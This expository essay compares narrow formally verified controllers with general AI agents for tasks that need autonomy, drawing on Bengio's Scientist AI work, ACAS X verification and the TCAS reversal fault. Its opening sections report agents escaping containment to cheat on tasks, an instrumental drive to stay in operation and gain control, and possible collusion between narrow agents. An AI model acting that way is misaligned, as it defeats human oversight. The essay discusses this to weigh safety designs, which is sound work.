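# Narrow verified controllers or general agents for the tasks that need autonomy

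## Which tasks need a machine that acts on its own

An AI system can be useful without acting. A *predictor* estimates how likely statements are to be true, and people decide what to do with the estimates. An *agent* chooses actions to achieve a goal. It might drive a car, or write and install software. The leading AI companies are mostly building general agents, which plan and act toward many kinds of goals, including ones their designers didn't specify. Some safety researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argue that predictors could provide much of the same benefit at much lower risk.

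Even if everyone had an excellent predictor, a machine would still have to act by itself where people are too slow, too few or too far away to approve each step. An airbag, for example, has to inflate before anyone could consult an adviser. These remaining tasks are called *residual autonomy*, and it is an open question whether narrow verified controllers or general agents should do them. A *narrow verified controller* is a program for one task that repeatedly reads measurements and picks an action from a fixed set, and comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written requirement. A predictor could help engineers design many of these, an idea related to K. Eric Drexler's picture of AI services, in which many task-bound systems take the place of one general agent. But the tasks may be too varied and messy for this approach, and may require general agents.

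It matters which tasks need a general agent, because developers train these agents partly by rewarding outcomes. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* links this kind of training to a run of incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks. For a system that chooses actions by their effect on a goal, staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps toward almost any goal. Bengio offers this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is even partly right, it is a reason to use simpler machines for the tasks they can do.

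### A predictor that only answers

Scientist AI is a design for such a predictor, under development at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. It takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns 0.05 for the claim that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a pair (x, y), where y is the statement and x is its context. The goal is a neural network Q whose answer Q(y | x) approximates the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability of y given x that follows from a prior and a fixed dataset. The network keeps no memory between queries.

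Two features of the training are supposed to keep the network from acquiring goals. First, the dataset separates facts from utterances, so "the Earth is flat" is recorded only as something a person wrote, and the network learns to explain such text instead of imitating its writers. Second, training never rewards the network for the consequences of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. A predictor would have the same incentive if its training score depended on what happened after it answered. Bengio and colleagues therefore ban any such signal from the training objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network. The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

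That ability makes a guardrail possible. Before releasing an answer, the software around the predictor, which LawZero calls the *scaffold*, obtains estimates of the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. In LawZero's example, the query is about a recipe for a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer carries a 30% chance of harm. If the chance without release were 5%, release would raise the log-odds from about −2.94 to −0.85, and the scaffold would withhold the answer at any threshold below about 2.1.

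Withholding an answer is a sensible default for a machine that answers questions, but doing nothing is not one for an aircraft on a collision course. Bengio and colleagues note that their analysis assumes doing nothing is the conservative option, and that where it isn't, the system needs a conservative action or policy to fall back on. Someone has to design that fallback, and for a fast task it has to be ready before an emergency starts.

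Whether anyone can build a predictor that deserves this much trust is a separate question. The 2026 paper contains a proof that the probability of training a dangerous one is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, but the safety argument depends on the claim that both numbers are small, and according to the paper neither can be directly computed in practice. The system itself is unfinished. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the system's core components. Assuming a trustworthy predictor is therefore generous for now, but it makes it possible to examine the acting part alone.

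### How much agency a task needs

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. *Intelligence* is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues contrast a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that has internet access and can send emails and execute code. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, such as a chess engine's preference for winning. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so eliminating any one would remove most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps intelligence but restricts affordances and goal-directedness.

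A narrow system keeps a goal, but its designers limit what it knows and what it can do. The 2025 paper briefly suggests that developers could train such a system on a limited dataset for one task, or distil it from a general model, and confine its actions to driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. If those limits make the risk of losing control small enough, such agents "might be operated safely". A non-agentic generalist could generate the training data, in a domain chosen to exclude persuasion and hacking. The paper argues cautiously that this approach is plausible, but no experiment supports it.

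It also comes with a caveat about collusion. Two narrow agents with complementary skills might cooperate at people's expense if that served both their goals, even if nobody programmed them to. To collude, a system must represent other agents and take them into account when it plans, which a learned driving agent might conceivably do but a thermostat will not. The caveat therefore applies much more to narrow *agents* than to narrow *controllers*, although separate controllers can still interact badly without colluding.

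The same paper gives the best reason to doubt that narrow systems will be enough. Learning systems gain a great deal from exposure to many tasks, because knowledge from one domain helps with reasoning in another. A narrow system has no knowledge from other domains to draw on in an unfamiliar situation.

By 2026 the position had shifted toward architecture. Bengio and colleagues now place any agency the system needs in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code" and use the predictor as a gate. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the gate might handle a proposed action such as deploying a software patch. The predictor estimates benefits, harms and uncertainty, and explicit criteria then let the patch proceed, send it for further verification or human approval, or block it and trigger a safer fallback. But the scaffold may also call an untrusted agentic model. *AI Safety* states that the whole system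 may then be agentic even though the predictor isn't, and leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work. The "auditable" code could therefore be either of the options in dispute, a ten-line rule or a wrapper around a general agent.

### A test for residual autonomy

A task belongs to the residual autonomy if people who have the predictor's advice still cannot do it, for at least one of these reasons:

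- Time: the situation passes the point of repair sooner than a person can notice it, understand it, decide and act.
- Number: decisions arrive faster than the available people can get through them, however easy each one is.
- Contact: nobody is on the spot, and messages arrive too late or not at all.

Nuclear regulators have used a version of the time condition for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the problem in 1978. Existing plants then relied on operators to respond to certain transients, according to NRC's *Item B-17*. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to compare the time available, which comes from engineering models of the fault, with the time required, which comes from task analysis, simulation or observation. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) usually calls for safety systems to start automatically if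 a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes.

Thirty minutes is far longer than a human reflex, and most of it is for diagnosis, since a power reactor can go wrong in many ways that look alike at first. ONR accepts that the figure may have limited value for simpler facilities. A good predictor would speed up diagnosis, so some tasks would no longer need a machine that acts on its own. It would not shorten an operator's walk to a valve, and the international guidance that ONR cites suggests 60 minutes for actions out in the plant, compared with 30 in the control room. Engineers can also give operators more time by supplying enough cooling water that nobody has to act early on.

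Spaceflight supplies the clearest cases of lost contact. Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, compare how long it takes to command a spacecraft from Earth with how quickly its surroundings change. When commanding takes longer, the spacecraft needs to decide on board. The Deep Impact mission had to hit a comet 7 km across at 10 km/s. Ground teams could not determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit in advance, so the probe steered itself. Its navigation program did one job, and engineers could model that job well enough to trust it. A proposed Mercury lander is harder. It would have to work through six weeks with no ground contact, and the functions that Amini and colleagues want on board such landers include planning, choosing what to study and recovering from faults. Both missions need a machine that acts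 on its own, but only Deep Impact looks like an easy case for a narrow controller, so comparing the two times doesn't settle how general the machine has to be.

Everyday tasks qualify for much the same reasons. An airbag qualifies because of time. It has a few hundredths of a second to act, and a person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. Spam filtering qualifies because of the number of messages. No single message is urgent, but checking a billion of them at five seconds each would keep about 174,000 people busy for an eight-hour day. Heating an empty holiday house qualifies because the owner can lose contact with it. The pipes take hours to freeze, but nobody is there, and the storm that brings the cold can also knock out the line.

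Choosing between two blood-pressure drugs fails the test for needing a machine that acts on its own. A predictor can estimate the chance of each side effect. The doctor and patient then have days to make one decision together, and they can act on the advice themselves. The number condition might change that verdict where one doctor serves fifty thousand people, so the test has to be applied to a task in a particular setting. The spam filter shows that some tasks that do need autonomy need only a very simple machine. It is nearly a predictor already, since it estimates the probability that a message is spam and a one-line rule then moves the message.

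### Model, specification and proof

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system does what its designers require. It has three parts, which a thermostat can illustrate.

The *environment model* describes the surroundings. Suppose the thermostat reads the room temperature exactly, once a minute. Between readings, the room warms by 0.1 to 0.3 °C if the heater is on and cools by 0 to 0.2 °C if it is off. The *specification* is the requirement that if the first reading is between 18 and 22 °C, every later reading is too. The controller turns the heater on below 19 °C, turns it off above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it was.

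The *proof* takes any reading in the permitted band and works out where the next one can fall:

- From a reading of 18 up to 19, the heater is on, and the next reading lies between 18.1 and 19.3.
- From a reading of 19 to 21, the heater may be on or off, and the next reading lies between 18.8 and 21.3.
- From a reading above 21 up to 22, the heater is off, and the next reading lies between 20.8 and 22.

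Every case ends inside the band, so by induction the temperature never leaves it at any reading. Testing could not prove this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of temperatures. The band is a *certificate*, an object that shows a property holds and is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A thermostat's certificate is easy to guess, but finding one for a complicated machine may be very difficult. Checking it is still mechanical, so engineers could accept a certificate from an AI system they don't trust.

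If somebody opens a window in January, the room loses half a degree a minute even with the heater running. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions no longer match the room. The specification can also be inadequate. It doesn't mention fuel, so a controller that heats an empty house all winter satisfies it. This is easy to fix for a thermostat, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it is not easy for AI behaviour in general, because a foolproof specification could require spelling out an exponentially large number of unacceptable acts. They consider this a problem for guaranteed safe AI, a framework built on formal proof against a safety specification. Their objection is strongest for a general agent, since a controller with two possible actions has far fewer ways to misbehave.

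Engineers could use a predictor at *design time* or at *run time*. At design time, they have weeks to ask it thousands of questions, including one that no proof can settle, which is how likely this room is to ever cool by more than 0.2 °C in a minute. At run time, the thermostat compares one number with 19 and 21 without consulting the predictor. The gate in the 2026 Scientist AI design checks each action at run time, so it can only protect tasks that can wait for the predictor's answer. A proof covers every action in advance and adds no delay at run time, but it relies on a model that can become outdated after the engineers write it.

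### Coverage, brittleness and maintenance burden

Narrow controllers and general agents can be compared on real tasks using three measures. One is *coverage*, the share of tasks needing autonomy that an approach can handle. Coverage depends on how tasks are counted. "Inflate the airbag" and "do the housework" could each count as one task, so a list with many narrow tasks like the first would overstate how much narrow controllers can do.

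*Brittleness* is how badly a system fails outside the conditions it was designed for. If the window is open, the thermostat keeps heating but the room gets chilly, which is a mild failure. If the sensor sticks at 15 °C, the thermostat keeps heating however hot the room gets. The proof assumed that neither situation would occur, and it didn't show that the second would be much worse. Designers can reduce brittleness with a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks the system as it runs and switches to a simpler backup when a safety condition is about to fail. For the thermostat, this could be a separate switch that cuts power to the heating at 30 °C.

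*Maintenance burden* is the work of revising, re-proving and redeploying a system as its task and surroundings change. If new windows change the cooling rate, someone has to redo three lines of arithmetic in the controller's proof. The work grows with the size of the controller and with the number of controllers, since each has its own proof and its own model that goes out of date. A general agent has no proof to redo, but after each retraining its developers have to test it again across everything it might do.

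## Aircraft collision avoidance: a controller computed from a probabilistic model

Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close a gap of five nautical miles in 20 seconds. If neither the pilots nor the air traffic controllers have noticed the conflict by then, there is too little time left for advice, so the task belongs to the residual autonomy. Large aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Congress made compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS decides whether the aircraft should climb or descend, and the pilots have to carry out its instruction.

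TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and raises an alert if the time to the closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small. It then compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot will respond after five seconds. Many further rules compensate for noisy sensors and for pilots who respond differently. Its planned successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces most of the rules with a large table of numbers. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory produced the table. The engineers specified how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer worked out the best advice for every situation in advance. ACAS X is the clearest precedent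 for turning predictions into a controller without building an agent.

### The model and the costs

The engineers posed the problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a list of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a penalty for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) describes an early version of the model in full. One part of the state is a countdown from 40 seconds to the moment when the two aircraft would be over the same point on the map. The rest is the height difference, the climb rate of each aircraft, the advisory issued a second ago, and whether the pilot is following it. The controller can issue no advisory, order a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute,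 or strengthen an earlier order, up to 2,500 feet per minute.

In the model, the other aircraft, or *intruder*, changes its climb rate at random each second, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second. The aircraft carrying ACAS X does the same while its pilot isn't following an advisory. A pilot who has just received an advisory has a 1/6 chance each second of starting to follow it, so the average delay is about five seconds.

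Engineers could use a predictor to estimate each of these numbers at design time, and it might help most with events too rare to show up in radar records. The table can only be as good as the pilot model used to compute it. According to The Air Current, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that 65% of pilots comply with orders to climb and 70% with orders to descend, and that compliance drops near the ground. The early model gave pilots a 1/6 chance of responding each second, which means about 97% would have responded within 20 seconds. It therefore overestimated pilot compliance, although Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the actual ACAS X model allows for a wide variety of response delays.

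The costs are a different kind of input because they reflect judgements about values, which a predictor can't simply supply. A near collision has a very large cost and an alert a small one, with extra costs for strengthening an order or reversing its direction. Alerts need a cost because false alarms erode pilots' trust. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision. No amount of data settles how many nuisance alerts are worth one avoided collision. The ACAS X team adjusted the system over six rounds of simulation, with experts reviewing the results and asking for changes each time.

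### Working backward from the collision

*Dynamic programming* works backward from the end. When no time is left, the penalty for every state is known, because the aircraft either have come too close or have not. For each state one second earlier, the computer works out the expected penalty of each action by averaging over the states that might follow. It stores the results and moves back another second.

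Let T_t(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with t seconds left, and choosing the best actions afterwards. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou give the recursion in this form:

T_0(s, a) = the cost of a near collision if s is one, and 0 otherwise

T_t(s, a) = c(s, a) + the expected value of [min over a′ of T_{t−1}(s′, a′)]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, and the expectation runs over the possible next states s′.

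A toy version is small enough to solve by hand. An aircraft is above an intruder, level with it or below it, and there are two time steps before they meet. Being level at the end carries a penalty of 100. At each step the system can order a climb, which carries a penalty of 10, or give no order, which carries none. A climb order moves the aircraft up one position with probability 0.9 and otherwise has no effect. An aircraft already above stays there. Without an order, an aircraft above or below stays where it is, but a level one drifts up with probability 1/4, drifts down with probability 1/4, and stays level with probability 1/2.

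With one step left, a level aircraft that stays has an expected cost of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Climbing costs 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20, so climbing is better, and the value of being level with one step left is 20. That number feeds into the calculation for two steps. Staying level now costs 0.5 × 20 = 10, and climbing costs 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12. The complete solution is:

| Position | One step left: stay | One step left: climb | Best | Two steps left: stay | Two steps left: climb | Best |
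|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 0 | 10 | Stay | 0 | 10 | Stay |
| Level | 50 | 20 | Climb | 10 | 12 | Stay |
| Below | 0 | 100 | Stay | 0 | 28 | Stay |

The best plan for a level aircraft is to wait one step, since the problem may go away by itself, and to climb only if it doesn't. The computation produced this plan without a rule about waiting. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same behaviour in plots from a simplified version of ACAS X, which delays an alert when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

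Waiting, however, leaves a 5% chance of collision in the toy problem, compared with 1% for climbing immediately and again if necessary. If the penalty for an alert were 1 instead of 10, the best plan would be to climb at once. The optimisation finds the best policy for the penalties it is given, and that policy can still accept some avoidable risk.

The real problem needed as many as 10 million states. There are more possible trajectories through them than particles in the universe, but dynamic programming doesn't require listing them. The computation took about 10 minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer in 2012, and the finished table occupied about 300 MB.

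In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. It did worse on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of over a third. The engineers hadn't modelled these approaches, so the system could treat two aircraft descending side by side as a threat even though both intended to land. A general agent with broad knowledge of aviation might have recognised this, which is a point in its favour. Extra alerts are a fairly mild failure for a situation outside the model, and the engineers planned a special mode for such approaches.

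### One lookup a second

Every second in flight, ACAS X reads its sensors and estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft. Since the sensors are noisy, the estimate is a probability distribution over states. The system then looks up the scores of the possible advisories in a table, interpolating between neighbouring entries, and picks the best advisory. It also adjusts for the ground and other aircraft. For example, if both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, they exchange messages so that they don't both climb.

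All the planning takes place on the ground, before the flight. In Bengio and colleagues' terms for the parts of agency, the table has a goal, which the costs define, but its knowledge is limited to a few numbers about two aircraft and its affordances to a short list of advisories. Its state doesn't represent the engineers who maintain it or the possibility of being switched off, so it can't plan about either, however well someone optimises it.

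### Checking the table against its own model

An optimal table can still behave in unexpected and undesirable ways. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou looked for such behaviour with *probabilistic model checking*, which computes the probability of an event across all the states of a model instead of sampling a few million simulated flights. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. It fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸ when they assumed that the pilot always responded at once. Nearly all the risk in the model therefore came from slow or unresponsive pilots, and a system that flew the manoeuvre itself would avoid most of it.

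Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also found a group of states in which the table issues no advisory although a collision is imminent. These states occur in roughly the last 12 seconds, when the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart in height. They attribute the missing advisories to the choice of costs. The chance of reaching such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting point, so a random simulation could easily miss the problem.

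Their check uses nearly the same probabilistic model as the optimisation, including its division of continuous motion into discrete steps, so a mistake in that model would affect both the table and the check. Another group therefore built a separate model and used it to prove properties of the advice.

### Safe regions

The specification for these proofs is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which would be a *near mid-air collision*. The forbidden zone is shaped like a hockey puck around the aircraft carrying ACAS X. No system can always keep an intruder out of this zone, because the aircraft may start too close together. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) therefore derives a *safe region* for each advisory, which is the set of positions and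 speeds from which following the advisory rules out a near mid-air collision.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of g or more, about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches that rate. A pilot who does only the minimum gains about 4t² feet in the first t seconds. The aircraft reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds, and its total gain is then 25t − 39 feet. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster will be higher, so this minimum path is the only one that needs checking against an intruder at or below the aircraft's original height.

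The aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If an intruder is flying level at the original height and the two are closing at 1,000 feet per second, the intruder is in the safe region when it is more than about 6,100 feet away. If the pilot keeps flying level for five seconds before responding, that distance grows to about 11,100 feet.

In general, let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, v the closing speed and h the intruder's height relative to the aircraft's starting height. For a climb order, the intruder is safe if at every future time t at least one of these conditions holds:

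- |r − vt| > 500, so the aircraft are far enough apart horizontally.
- h < (height gained by time t) − 100, so the intruder passes far enough below.

Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved that if every advisory comes from its safe region, no near collision can occur, whatever vertical acceleration the pilot chooses within the limits of the advisory. Because a condition on every future time is hard for a computer to test, they also derived an equivalent formula that doesn't mention time. Its boundary consists of straight lines and pieces of parabolas. Deriving the formula and proving the equivalence took a lot of manual work. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022) later automated this work for two-dimensional motion in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*.

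The formulas use symbols for quantities such as the pilot's delay and acceleration. If the FAA changes the table, the proof remains valid and only the comparison with the table has to be redone, which reduces one part of the maintenance work.

### Comparing the regions with the table

The table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 interpolation regions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, estimate that a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin and colleagues used the safe regions to check each stored state by arithmetic, covering all 648,591,384,375 combinations of values for which the table holds scores. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, report that one such run took 480 processor cores about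 eight days.

In the 2015 comparison, with a three-second pilot delay, 2.3% of the states, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice failed the safety condition although another advisory would have met it. The remaining 97.7% were not all safe, because they include states in which no available advisory met the condition. The 2016 paper gives enough detail to separate those states from the safe ones. Of the roughly 196 billion states it covers in which no advisory was yet in force, about 15 billion were counterexamples and another 10 to 13 billion had no advisory that met the condition. By subtraction, the table's advice was provably safe in about 86% of them, assuming that the positions of both aircraft are known perfectly and that the intruder flies straight.

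In one alarming counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. The two would pass each other safely if both carried on, but the table issues "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and the intruder comes down on top of the aircraft about 20 seconds later. The cause was the table's poor estimate of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

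Many other counterexamples were false alarms. The 2015 proof assumed the pilot would follow each advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. When Jeannin and colleagues turned counterexamples into test encounters, the full system resolved many of them by strengthening the advisory. So in 2016 they defined a weaker condition, *safeable*, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the near collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 900 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

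These are more worrying because no later order can correct them. In one, both aircraft are descending and the intruder is 300 feet higher but coming down faster. The table returns an order to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent order that could follow, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to avoid the intruder, whereas an immediate order to climb would have worked. Jeannin and colleagues passed such cases to the ACAS X designers as stress tests. They also proposed ways to build the safe regions into the system, for example by penalising unsafe advice heavily in the optimisation, or by adding a runtime monitor that would check the table's choice in flight and replace it if it fell outside the safe region.

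The comparison covered only the stored states, but an aircraft will almost always be between them, where interpolation can produce advice that the table gives at neither neighbouring state. Suppose climbing has a penalty of 0 at one stored state and 10 at the next, descending has 10 and 0, and levelling off has 4 at both. Halfway between, climbing and descending each have a penalty of 5, so the system picks levelling off, which is the best choice at neither stored state. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test, not a verification of the table. They proved that advice inside the safe regions is safe in their model, but the counterexamples show that the version of ACAS X they tested did not always give such advice.

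### An intruder that can manoeuvre

The proofs of 2015 and 2016 assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Most aircraft usually do, but an intruder's pilot who suddenly notices the danger may well climb, descend or turn. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treated the encounter as a game between two players. The intruder may change its vertical speed at any moment, with an acceleration up to some limit c, and the other aircraft doesn't know what acceleration the intruder has chosen. They proved that the other aircraft still has a *winning strategy*, a way of flying that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within that limit.

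The strategy is to accelerate in the relevant direction at the minimum the advisory requires plus c, so that the aircraft gains on the intruder even in the worst case. Once the aircraft reaches the advised speed relative to the intruder, it stops accelerating, and it corrects again if the intruder's movements push it out of the permitted range. The strategy works, and the theorem holds, only if the aircraft can accelerate harder than the intruder by at least the amount the advisory calls for.

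The game proofs are stronger than the earlier proofs on the intruder's behavior but weaker on the pilot's. The earlier proofs show that any response that obeys the advisory is safe, whereas the game proofs show only that a safe response exists. A pilot who does only the minimum the advisory requires may not choose it. An autopilot could follow the winning strategy exactly, so the result suits uncrewed aircraft better than airliners.

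Turning remains difficult, and Cleaveland and colleagues allow the intruder limited horizontal manoeuvres only in their simplest type of model, where a single advisory has to be enough for the whole encounter. Their models with follow-up advisories allow only vertical manoeuvres and were much harder to prove, taking roughly 3,000 proof steps each, compared with 163 for the simplest model.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

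Tables grow quickly as engineers add variables, and small aircraft have little room for computers. In 2018, Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and Michael Owen trained a deep neural network to approximate the ACAS X table, which reduced both the storage and the running time. But the network doesn't reproduce the table exactly, so checking the table's entries no longer establishes what the system will do, and someone has to verify the network itself.

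This is possible for small networks of a common type, in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which units are on and which are off makes the whole network a linear function, which is easy to analyse. For example, take a network with one input x and two units, whose output is max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1). Proving that the output never exceeds 1 for x from 0 to 2 requires checking only two cases. Up to x = 1, only the first unit is on and the output is x, which is at most 1. Above x = 1, both units are on and the output is 2 − x, which is less than 1. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so verification programs have to rule out large groups at once.

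The same approach can prove, for instance, that a collision avoidance network never advises a left turn when an intruder is close on the left. That property concerns a single decision, but a collision results from a series of decisions combined with the motion of two aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues object that the solvers used for this work don't handle continuous motion and need regions with straight edges, while the boundaries of safe regions are curved. *Reachability analysis*, which Julian and Kochenderfer applied to collision avoidance networks in 2021, can connect the network's individual decisions to the aircraft's motion over time. It starts with a set of possible states, computes a set large enough to contain every state that could follow under the network's advice, and repeats. If the computed set never includes a near collision, the system is safe in the model. If it does,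 the result is inconclusive, because the set also contains states the aircraft could never reach.

This work is relevant to the choice between narrow controllers and general agents because the network is a learned system, as opaque to a human reader as any other. It can be verified because it is small, it has few inputs, and engineers can specify precisely what it must not do, none of which is true of a general agent.

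### A long wait for service

ACAS X is now a family of systems: ACAS Xa for airliners, Xo for special operations such as parallel approaches, Xu for uncrewed aircraft, sXu for small uncrewed aircraft and Xr for helicopters. Avoiding other aircraft took several controllers, each with its own standards and approvals, though it may sound like one task.

An FAA technical standard for Xa took effect in February 2020. In September 2023, Maggard (2023) told equipment makers in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that the agency had received no applications for certification under the standard and had granted none. European rules didn't allow Xa until the European Commission (2025) amended them in February 2025. Operators of larger aircraft in Europe have been allowed to use either Xa or the current version of TCAS since 10 March 2025, FlightGlobal reported.

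Xa is permitted, but AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that it was still not deployed. US rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types, and Cam Morast, a product manager at the equipment maker ACSS, expected it to arrive between 2035 and 2040. Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, is closer to deployment. ACSS is working on it for programmes at Northrop Grumman and Lockheed, and plans to certify it in 2027. Reliable Robotics, which develops uncrewed cargo aircraft, intends to combine Xu with radar so that its aircraft can also avoid gliders, balloons and other aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

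This timetable has come under pressure since 29 January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Replacing TCAS with Xa on the airliner would not have helped much. The designers of both systems chose to suppress climb and descend orders close to the ground, and FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* quotes the FAA's programme manager, Neal Suchy, as saying that either would have given only a traffic alert. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of Xr on the helicopter alerted its crew 73 seconds before the collision.

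The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft currently required to carry TCAS, and study whether the cut-off could be lower. Congress has been more cautious. According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, the ALERT Act would set up a committee to make recommendations on requiring ACAS Xa. The NTSB judged that a version of the bill did not fully implement its recommendations. In June 2026 the House and Senate were still negotiating over the ALERT Act and a rival bill.

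In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues expected the table to make maintenance cheap, since engineers could compute a new one and upload it to aircraft without changing any code. Computing a table was quick, but in 2015 Jeannin and colleagues did not expect ACAS X to be in operation until around 2020. Airliners still rely on the hand-written rules of TCAS, and in October 2026 Morast's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* recommended that pilots combine TCAS with better traffic displays.

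## The TCAS reversal fault: how long a known error stayed in service

TCAS is a narrow controller too, but engineers wrote its rules by hand and tested them by simulating encounters. In April 2000, European researchers reported that the newest version, 7.0, could keep two aircraft at the same height until they collided. European rules let aircraft keep using it until December 2015. Some of that delay came from the hand-written rules, and a computed controller might avoid that part. The rest would affect any system that has to be approved and installed in thousands of aircraft.

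### Why version 7.0 did not reverse

When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their units coordinate by radio so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. Suppose aircraft A is told to descend and aircraft B to climb, but B's crew descends. A's crew follows its order, so both aircraft descend. The remedy is a *reversal*, which changes A's order to a climb and B's to the descent its crew is already flying.

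The previous version, 6.04a, never reversed its advice against another aircraft with TCAS. Chludzinski (2009) explains in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* that the designers had assumed pilots would follow their advisories. Pilots didn't always follow them, so version 7.0 allowed these reversals. But it would not reverse while two converging aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in height, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from the European air traffic organisation. Some margin makes sense because altitude readings can be too coarse to show which of two aircraft at nearly the same height is higher. But in a *vertical chase*, where both aircraft climb or both descend, they can stay within that margin until they meet.

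Another rule gave priority to the aircraft with the lower transponder address, a fixed identification number. This could stop the complying aircraft from starting a reversal. The unit with priority did not check whether its own crew was complying.

Lincoln Laboratory's in-depth tests of version 7.0 couldn't have revealed the problem. Time and money were short, so the tests covered only encounters between TCAS aircraft in which both pilots complied, even though reversals were added mainly to protect a crew when the other crew didn't comply. The laboratory raised other concerns about the reversal rules in December 1999, too late to change the release.

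### Yaizu, 31 January 2001

Two accidents are usually blamed on this fault. In the first, off Yaizu in Japan, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing through 37,000 feet while a DC-10 of the same airline cruised at that height on a crossing path. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed the last minute:

- 15:54:15: A conflict warning appears on the controllers' radar screen.
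- 15:54:27: A trainee controller, confusing the two flights, tells the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet.
- 15:54:34: TCAS orders the DC-10 to descend and, a second later, the 747 to climb. The 747's captain has already cut the thrust and follows the controller.
- 15:54:43: Both aircraft begin to lose height.
- 15:54:49: TCAS orders the DC-10 to descend faster.
- 15:54:55: The supervisor takes over the radio and tells "JAL957" to descend. No such flight is in the area.
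- 15:55:02: The supervisor tells the 747 to climb, but its crew doesn't respond.
- 15:55:06: TCAS orders the 747 to climb faster.
- 15:55:11: The aircraft pass each other.

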